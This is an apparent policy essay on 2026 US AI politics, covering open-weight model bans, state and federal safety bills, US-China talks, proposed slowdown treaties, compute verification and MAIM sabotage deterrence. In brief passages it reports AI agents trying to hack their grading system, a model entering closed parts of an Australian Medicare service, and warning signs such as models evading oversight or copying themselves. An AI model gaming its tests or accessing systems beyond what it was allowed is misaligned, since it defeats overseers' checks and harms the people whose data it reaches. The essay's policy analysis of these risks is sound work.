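In July officials considered banning Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the industry's response to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones. On July 24 technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By early August 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

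The letter argues that open models widen access, keep prices down and free customers from depending on one supplier. It admits that developers cannot control a model's weights after releasing them, but says that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. It also defends distillation as a widely used technique and asks for targeted action against unlawful copying.

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that the companies acted mainly on principle. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, can cut its costs by using open ones. OpenAI signed later, and she suggests it did not want the government deciding which models companies may offer.

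Amodei did not sign the letter, but he also opposed a ban. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop the Chinese army or criminals. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim about defence, particularly in biology.

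*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that worrying about capability in "the wrong state's hands" may be good American policy but "is not a safety argument". That criticism is fair for the chip controls, but compulsory tests would apply to Anthropic's own models too.

Commercial interest predicts who signed this letter better than beliefs about the race do. OpenAI supported both the letter and, four days later, the employees' call for tools to slow AI down, although the two are hard to reconcile. Commercial interest explains Anthropic's position less well, because Amodei argued against a ban that would have protected the company from cheap competitors.

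### State laws and the attempt to override them

The states passed the first American laws aimed at frontier AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days (KQED, *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, 2025). Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill. It preferred a federal law but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025).

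New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators originally passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The Trump administration has tried repeatedly to override such laws. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reproduces part of a draft order that leaked in November 2025. The draft called SB 53 a burdensome law based on "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk and blamed "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws like California's. The order Trump signed on December 11 left out the criticism of SB 53 but created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress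 a framework that would override these laws, but Congress has not enacted it.

The draft clearly shows the division shaping policy, because officials wanted to remove a safety law on the grounds that the danger was imaginary. But most of the resistance came from people with concerns other than extinction. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators from both parties wanted to protect children, musicians and the powers of their own states. That autumn, Republican governors also objected to the attempt to override state laws.

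### The bills before Congress

Since then, most serious proposals in Congress have combined new federal safety duties with limits on state law. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum considers the rules for frontier models the most important part of the draft for many companies. Axios noted in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White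 House had been sceptical of any strict requirements.

Senators negotiated a separate bill. They discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The bill would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

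The senators could not agree on how far to go, as Gold (2026) had reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. On September 16 a coalition including Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute sent Senate leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Citing the summer's incidents, the coalition asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits, and urged the leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would even introduce a bill before the election. Sources said disagreements with Anthropic were holding up an agreement between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz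 and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026).

In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, and on the same day a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

On October 16, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The Next Web reported that outside evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the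 main AI safety bill before Congress. He thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

He has a point, since in June officials stopped two models with a letter. Anthropic lost its best products for 18 days, and it understandably wants a judge to examine the evidence first. But "imminent" is a very demanding test for a danger that Amodei expects to grow over months. Anthropic is also about to sell shares, so it has an obvious interest in writing a bill that makes its models hard to block, even if it also fears catastrophe.

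### Money and votes in the midterms

Supporters and opponents of regulation also spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wanted one national framework for AI and argued that differing state laws would help China. Meta put $65 million into its own campaign groups, mostly for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards.

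Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But it found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A Democratic wave helps any group that backed more Democrats, and many of the groups' advertisements were about other subjects, such as immigration. The results are therefore better evidence of who will write the next bill than of what voters think of racing.

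The law firm WilmerHale found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI. They talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, none of which is central to the argument over whether to race or stop.

### What the public wants

Poll results on the pace of AI are much clearer. The first two polls in the table are from autumn 2026. Gallup conducted the third in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

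| Poll | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| Gallup, 2025 | Should the government keep safety and data-security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go as fast as possible |

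In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties thought AI was moving too fast. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one. On these questions, the public is far closer to people who want to slow down than to those who want to race.

But none of these questions mentions China, and someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want America to stay ahead. "Somewhat concerned" is also a mild answer to a question about extinction, and a person who gives it may still vote based on electricity prices. Surveys about nuclear war found a similar gap between what people feared and what they considered most important.

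Most Americans already wanted safety rules in 2025, while the federal government was removing them, so public opinion explains the timing of policy poorly. It better explains why politicians of both parties would not risk abolishing state laws without replacing them.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Safety has received less and less attention at international summits. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and explain which risks would stop them from releasing a model.

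At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, but for different reasons. Vance objected to excessive regulation, while Britain said the text did not do enough to address global governance or national security.

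India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, which also covered jobs, energy use and access to computing power. The United States, China and more than 80 other countries and organisations endorsed the declaration, but everything in it was voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

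The American position at the Paris and New Delhi summits came from the race to build powerful AI, but the change of subject had other causes. France had begun to widen the agenda before Trump returned to office, and it used its summit to attract investment. India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries in 2026 found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America, which suggests that delegates in New Delhi would have talked about opportunity in any case.

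The two largest sets of binding rules outside the United States do not fit the division either. China has required developers to register public chatbots since 2023, largely so the state can control what the chatbots tell people. The European Union's AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, grew mainly out of product safety and fundamental rights. Oldenburg and Papyshev connect the act to critical scholars who worry about present harms.

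### Whether security talk produces contradictory policy

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells argue that US policies conflict because officials talk about security in different ways. They coded 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and news media. Some texts described AI as a threat, identifying an enemy and calling for urgent action, while others described it as a risk that ordinary regulation could manage.

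Two official texts differ widely in how much attention they give to military themes and regulation. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentioned China 696 times, military themes made up 10.7% of the coded passages and regulation 3.3%. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, military themes made up 1.6% and regulation 20.3%. Statements by scientists mostly presented humanity as the thing to protect, while in Aschenbrenner's essays it was the "free world".

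The study shows that officials used different language, but it does not trace how that language led to decisions. The two texts also come from different years and institutions, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that they cannot separate an institution's influence from the governing party's.

The events of June 2026 are a better test of the argument, and they partly support it. The export order was urgent, secretive and exceptional, which is how governments treat threats according to securitisation theory. It also contradicted Trump's promise ten days earlier not to require licences. The Internet Governance Project reported critics' complaints that even the voluntary review had no written standards and no right of appeal. But Congress has contradicted itself without any emergency, by proposing federal safety duties in the same bills that would remove state ones. Lobbying and bargaining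 also explain the loosened controls on chip sales better than security talk does.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also point out that a measure meant to protect one nation can protect everyone. If Washington made companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal. The June 2 order works this way, since when the NSA helps fix a software flaw, the fix protects other countries too. The benefit disappears when officials see the rival's progress as the main danger, because each side's protective measures then give the other a reason to speed up.

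Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race and talk of extinction have both let AI developers decide how much risk the public should bear, and have lowered the standards for military AI. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should estimate risks and elected institutions should decide which to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and no government has set a comparable limit for AI.

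American policy in 2026 supports part of this criticism, since the NSA's threshold for a covered model is classified and four companies are working on the scale for jailbreaks. But the criticism is too broad when applied to people worried about extinction. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing some military uses, and the groups that wrote to the Senate in September asked for the government, "not AI companies", to set the standards.

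### Which decisions the division explains

The division mostly explains what the American government has refused to do. Trump cited the lead over China when he called off the May order and again when he rejected a slowdown in September. His officials treated catastrophic risk as speculation when they attacked SB 53, and his delegations turned down international governance at two summits. These decisions are hard to make sense of unless Trump and his officials believed that the United States was in a race and that safety rules would slow it down.

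Governments have usually acted after an incident. Mythos led to the June 2 order, and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face gave new force to the Senate talks. Commercial interest explains most of the signatures on the open-weights letter and much of the fight over state laws, where companies wanted a single set of rules and hoped it would be light. Neither explanation fits the export order well. Perhaps the closest is a fear of foreign hackers, made worse by a quarrel.

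The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will be a harder test of how much the belief in a race shapes law. Democrats will hold the majority, the public will think AI is moving too fast, and there will have been a recent series of incidents, so all the other pressures will favour a law. If Trump vetoes a strong safety bill because of China, the belief in a race will have outweighed those pressures.

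## Proposed agreements to slow or stop development

Even a strong American safety law would not bind Chinese developers, so most people who want to slow AI down eventually propose an agreement between the two countries. The proposals differ in who would sign, what they would limit and how violations would be detected. They also differ in where each country would stand relative to its rival, which may matter most to whether anyone signs.

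### Who gains from a limit

Suppose the best American models score 100 on a capability scale, the best Chinese models score 80, and both improve by 10 points a quarter. The table shows what each would score after a year under four different rules.

| Rule | United States | China | Time China would need to reach the American score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 140 | 120 | 6 months |
| Halt today | 100 | 80 | Forever |
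| Speed limit of 2 points a quarter | 108 | 88 | 2.5 years |
| Common ceiling of 110 | 110 | 110 | Already level |

A speed limit on AI development that applied equally to both countries could stretch a six-month American lead to two and a half years, so China has reason to refuse it. A common ceiling on AI capabilities would eliminate the lead once China reached it, which gives the United States reason to refuse.

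The usual reply is that a lead frozen by an agreement is worth much less than a lead in a race to superintelligence. China already accepts being second, and could tolerate staying there if neither country could use its AI to dominate the other. Most countries without nuclear weapons accepted a similar bargain under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, but none of them was the second most powerful country in the world or six months from catching up with the leader.

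### Treaties that ban superintelligence

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from Miotti's group ControlAI, starts with national laws that would forbid the most dangerous kinds of work, such as using AI systems to improve AI systems, and require licenses for large training runs. The aim is to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would then sign a treaty creating a commission to set limits on computing power, a tribunal to rule on violations, and a joint laboratory for safer research. Members would share what the laboratory produced, which would give countries a reason to join.

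In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement article by article. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Inspectors would monitor training runs of more than 10²² operations, and the agreement would ban runs of more than 10²⁴. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

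Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored data centre. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist could still own a few chips but could do little with them that the agreement forbids.

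The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or force against the offending site. That could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent, especially if the suspected violator has nuclear weapons and the evidence is ambiguous. People who think superintelligence would kill everyone will accept this risk. A more modest reply is that the United States and China would not need to bomb each other, because each could respond to cheating by resuming its own AI development. The threat of force would then apply mainly to weaker countries. This makes the plan more workable, but it also confirms Hobson and Corry's fear that a few powers would police everyone else in humanity's name.

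### Slower development in the open

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes Kokotajlo's proposal for a verified slowdown. Companies would keep developing AI but share everything except their trained models.

If developers had to publish their methods, less inspection would be needed, because they couldn't easily build up a secret lead and outside scientists could test their claims about safety. This openness would also weaken the motive to rush, as it did in Gan's model.

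However, people who never signed the agreement could read the same publications. Each better method reduces the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model, so openness could let a small group build one sooner. Secrets do already leak through spies, departing employees and distillation, as supporters can point out, but leaks are usually slower and less complete than publication. Openness would also leave the American advantage in chips intact, since China would know everything that American companies knew but have fewer chips to use it on.

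### Brakes agreed in advance

Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow and former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, assumes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments will not agree on privacy, censorship or military uses. But she thinks neither would benefit from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or help someone cause a biological disaster. She would therefore have them negotiate when to slow or stop AI development, rather than how fast it may advance.

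Governments would first agree on warning signs. Her suggestions include:

- a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in computing power
- methods that make it much harder for people to see what a system is doing

The parties would also agree which steps in development must slow or pause when a warning sign appears. They would act before the dangerous capability arrived, because by then it might be too late to intervene.

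Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". If *d* is the chance of getting caught, *g* the gain from cheating unnoticed and *c* the cost of getting caught, cheating pays when

(1 − *d*)*g* > *dc*.

If the gain from undetected cheating (*g*) is 100 and the cost of being caught (*c*) is 50, inspectors need a 67% chance of catching a cheat to deter cheating. If *c* rises to 200, they need only a 33% chance. But the formula assumes that somebody can still impose the cost. A state might be beyond punishment once its secret project had produced a superintelligence under its control, so inspectors have to discover the project well before it succeeds.

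Some of her warning signs have arguably appeared already. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to hack their grading system. A strict pact would therefore stop American companies first, while a loose one might come into force too late. Officials in Washington would probably see a strict pact as holding back the country in the lead. But China would also have to stop when it reached the same point. Her pact would then work like the common ceiling in the table, under which the United States loses its lead but Beijing has a reason to sign.

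In 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that the United States commit in advance to a threshold marking the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI research by AI systems makes progress much faster. Once experts judged that AI had crossed the threshold, the country would pause development for about a month and invite other countries to a convention to draft treaties for what came next. Only one government would need to act at first, and negotiations would wait until the danger was harder to deny.

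A month is very short for this. Delegates took two months to finish the United Nations Charter in San Francisco in 1945, after the great powers had spent years preparing. Diplomats could likewise prepare drafts before the threshold. The larger problem is that the United States would have to stop when its lead seemed most valuable. A rival that kept going with automated research could gain far more than a month of normal progress. A president who had promised to pause would face great pressure to break the promise.

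### An agency or a single project

In June 2026, OpenAI called for an international body that could slow development. An obvious comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which leaves nuclear technology under national control and sends inspectors. Its record is mixed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a secret weapons programme. Governments then agreed to widen the agency's powers, but it still has to refer serious violations to the UN Security Council. An AI agency with the same rules could not punish the United States or China because each can veto the Council's decisions, a problem Baruch tried to solve in 1946.

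Under other proposals, countries would build advanced AI together. In 2023 Miotti and two colleagues suggested a multinational consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to develop it. A single project would face no pressure from rivals and could stop whenever its tests gave worrying results. But if it made a serious mistake, no other developer would be working on a safer approach, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Dean Ball's objection to a government monopoly applies fully here. The best reply is to divide control by requiring several governments to approve each large training run, though their vetoes could leave the project unable to decide anything.

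Forethought, MacAskill's research group, has studied the satellite consortium Intelsat as a model for sharing control of AI. Eleven countries set up Intelsat in 1964. The United States started with a 61% share and accepted a smaller one as other countries joined, because it wanted a single global system. Intelsat shows that a leader can give up some control of a technology in return for wide membership. But the Soviet Union set up its own network in 1971 and did not join Intelsat until 1991. A joint AI project without China would enlarge the American effort but not end the race.

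### Pressure as a way to win a deal

None of these plans explains why China would sign. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. China would then compare the deal with a race made harder by throttling, and might accept terms that would seem unfair compared with today's race.

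An agreement to slow AI development would most obviously limit computing power, which Washington has begun to restrict for other reasons. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Nvidia H200 remained the best chip China could buy, with a licence. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models, so the administration doesn't seem eager to give up that lead in an agreement.

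This kind of threat may push China to become self-sufficient, after which it would no longer work. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they wanted to build their own chips. He also thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right, the threat could still work for some time.

China would also have to believe that the pressure would end if it signed. That is plausible, since the Trump administration has loosened chip controls as part of wider bargains before. However, any extra chips China received for signing would leave it better equipped to race if the deal collapsed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, finds American policy divided between making deals with China and strictly enforcing its controls, and predicts something in between. Salib's plan needs controls strict enough to hurt China and, at the same time, a government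 willing to relax them in exchange for a slowdown.

### What inspectors could see

Inspectors would start with the factories. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could use those companies' records to build a register of where each chip goes. They would also need access in China, which makes some chips of its own. Chips already in use are harder to trace. If the world has 10 million chips and 1% are missing from the register, 100,000 are unaccounted for, as many as the dangerous training run uses in the earlier example about Barnett's work.

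It would be difficult to use 100,000 H100 chips in one place without anyone noticing. With servers and cooling, each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the building, its power lines and its cooling equipment. But 1,000 chips need only about 1.4 megawatts, and someone could hide them in an ordinary factory.

Electricity meters can show whether a data centre is running but are poor evidence of what it is doing. This makes a complete halt much easier to check than a limit, because inspectors can seal the chips or confirm that they are idle. Under a limit, the centre would still serve customers, and inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training. The two have become more alike because, in much of modern training, a model produces large numbers of answers for a program to grade, which looks similar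 to answering customers.

Inspectors would therefore need to look at the computation itself. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, described a way to do this in 2023:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on.
2. The developer gives inspectors a record of how it trained the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, repeat small pieces of the training and check that the results match the snapshots.

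Inspectors can detect forbidden training without examining every registered chip. If a developer secretly uses 1% of its registered chips for such training, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. These checks would not cover unregistered chips.

In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, such as whistleblower protections. If one method failed, another might still catch the violation. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance, but many of the devices have yet to be built or properly tested. Each country would also worry that inspectors would steal its models. Sealed devices that report only whether a developer is obeying the rules might help, if both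 sides could examine how they were made.

AI could do some of the monitoring. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help verify compliance with arms control agreements and let countries make binding commitments. The parties would first have to trust the AI, which is hard when they need the treaty because they don't know how to control AI.

### How the checks could lose their force

A limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. At the slowest rate of improvement Barnett uses, threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as good as GPT-4 after a little under three years. At the fastest rate, 60-fold a year, it would take about nine months. Those rates come from a period of intense research and would presumably fall if a treaty reduced that research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore wants to restrict research as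 well as chips, even though research cannot be counted the way chips can.

Developers can also spread training over many small sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect led the training of a model with 10 billion parameters on computers across three continents, using about a trillion words and word fragments. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each word or fragment gives a total of about 6 × 10²² operations. The draft agreement would allow this run under monitoring, but a run using 17 times as much computation would exceed its limit. Coordinating a hundred hidden sites would be slower and less efficient than using one large data centre, and more people would know about them, but satellites would not find them.

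A cheater could also start with an existing open-weight model and train it further, so the draft sets a tighter limit of 10²³ operations on additional training.

Inspectors who catch every violation within a month might be fast enough today but too slow once AI systems do most AI research.

### The Washington summit

The American and Chinese governments have not adopted any of these designs and so far have agreed mainly to talk. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold new AI safety talks. Former American officials supported the talks because Washington would learn about China's advances, risks and weaknesses, a reason that people who want to win the race could also accept.

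Bessent made a more specific offer on September 20, when he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before Xi Jinping's state visit. He proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that might affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". The two sides did not discuss chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Omitting export controls made agreement easier, but they are the leverage Salib would use and the grievance Chinese writers mention most.

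Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On September 25, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote in *Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly.

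| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean the talks are about AI far beyond human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text kept "AI". The two governments also seem to count the meetings differently. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during September's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

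The more serious disagreement is about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that they must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November round from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for more countries to have a voice. It also proposed that the two governments agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents each must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one fails to report.

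The September announcements did not explain when or how the U.S.-China AI channel would be used. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, compares it to the Cold War "red telephone" but finds it unclear which incidents would justify a call. By mid-November nobody had said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

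In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare data service that were closed to the public. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. This delay suggests that a telephone line to Beijing will be of little use until companies have to report such incidents quickly to their own government.

### What November produced

The November round was supposed to deal with specifics. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported on November 11 that Bessent had said in a speech that the dialogue would protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. EconoTimes adds that he expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, neither of which was in China's public summary.

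On November 19 Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it. The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". The only detail to emerge came from Bessent, who told CNBC that both leaders had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

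This promise goes further than a November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It might reduce the danger of a war that starts by machine error. But the evidence for it is mostly Bessent's account, he did not define "major action", and an outsider can't easily check whether a human made a decision. The promise also doesn't limit how capable either country's AI may become, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with their competition.

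The Shenzhen meeting was separate from the expert dialogue planned in September. On November 24, a caption to an essay in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described that dialogue as due in November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session or a result by the end of the month. In the essay, Abiri suggested that the talks next address what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a modest start, since both countries already test some models and a shared minimum requirement would not force either to give up its competitive position.

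Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will also have to deal with a trade truce that runs only until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

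## Proposed measures for a world in which rivalry continues

If the United States and China never agree to limit AI development, each could still act alone to make the rivalry less dangerous. A government could threaten to sabotage a rival that gets too close to superintelligence, or try to reassure that rival. It could also keep powerful AI from spreading, prepare for attacks and accidents, or share what it learns about safety. These measures often conflict. For example, securing a data centre against thieves also makes it harder for a worried rival to watch or disable.

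### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that a government would have a strong reason to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would put everyone in danger if it lost control.

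MAIM would turn that impulse into an open threat:

1. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects, at first by spying.
2. It warns them which work it will not tolerate. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers.
3. If a rival goes ahead, the state responds in stages, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.
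4. Rivals expect this response, so they avoid the forbidden work and accept inspections to prove it.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. But under MAIM, a state acts before it is attacked. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

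David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tested the idea against the usual theory of deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). For the threat to work, he argues, seven conditions must hold:

- A state cannot build superintelligence without crossing the red line.
- Its rivals can see when it crosses the line.
- They can explain clearly where the line is.
- They are able to carry out the threat.
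- They are willing to, despite the cost to themselves.
- The threatened loss outweighs what the state hopes to gain.
- Its leaders respond to costs and benefits.

He thinks MAIM is weakest on the red line. AI takes over research gradually, so a state can always go slightly further without giving its rivals a clear reason to attack. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and nobody could say on which day that crossed a red line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch, by contrast, is unmistakable. They add that a government could see a rival's data centre and still misjudge the AI inside it, a problem that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also raises. Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular, because a state needs inspections to know when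 to carry out its threat but gets them only if the threat already works.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The comparison with the power grid supports their argument only a little, because everyone would recognise a national blackout as an attack, while training AI models is a normal business activity.

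The critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined country. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of the chips in a data centre, a training run planned for 90 days would take about 101 days. He has seen players sabotage each other's projects in several tabletop exercises, and it slowed both sides without stopping either, though he admits the sample is small. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

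According to Hendrycks and Khoja, large data centres are hard to hide underground, and states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A country that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, and its rivals would learn that it was willing to ignore their warnings. Their argument is plausible, but these obstacles would only slow a race that MAIM is meant to deter.

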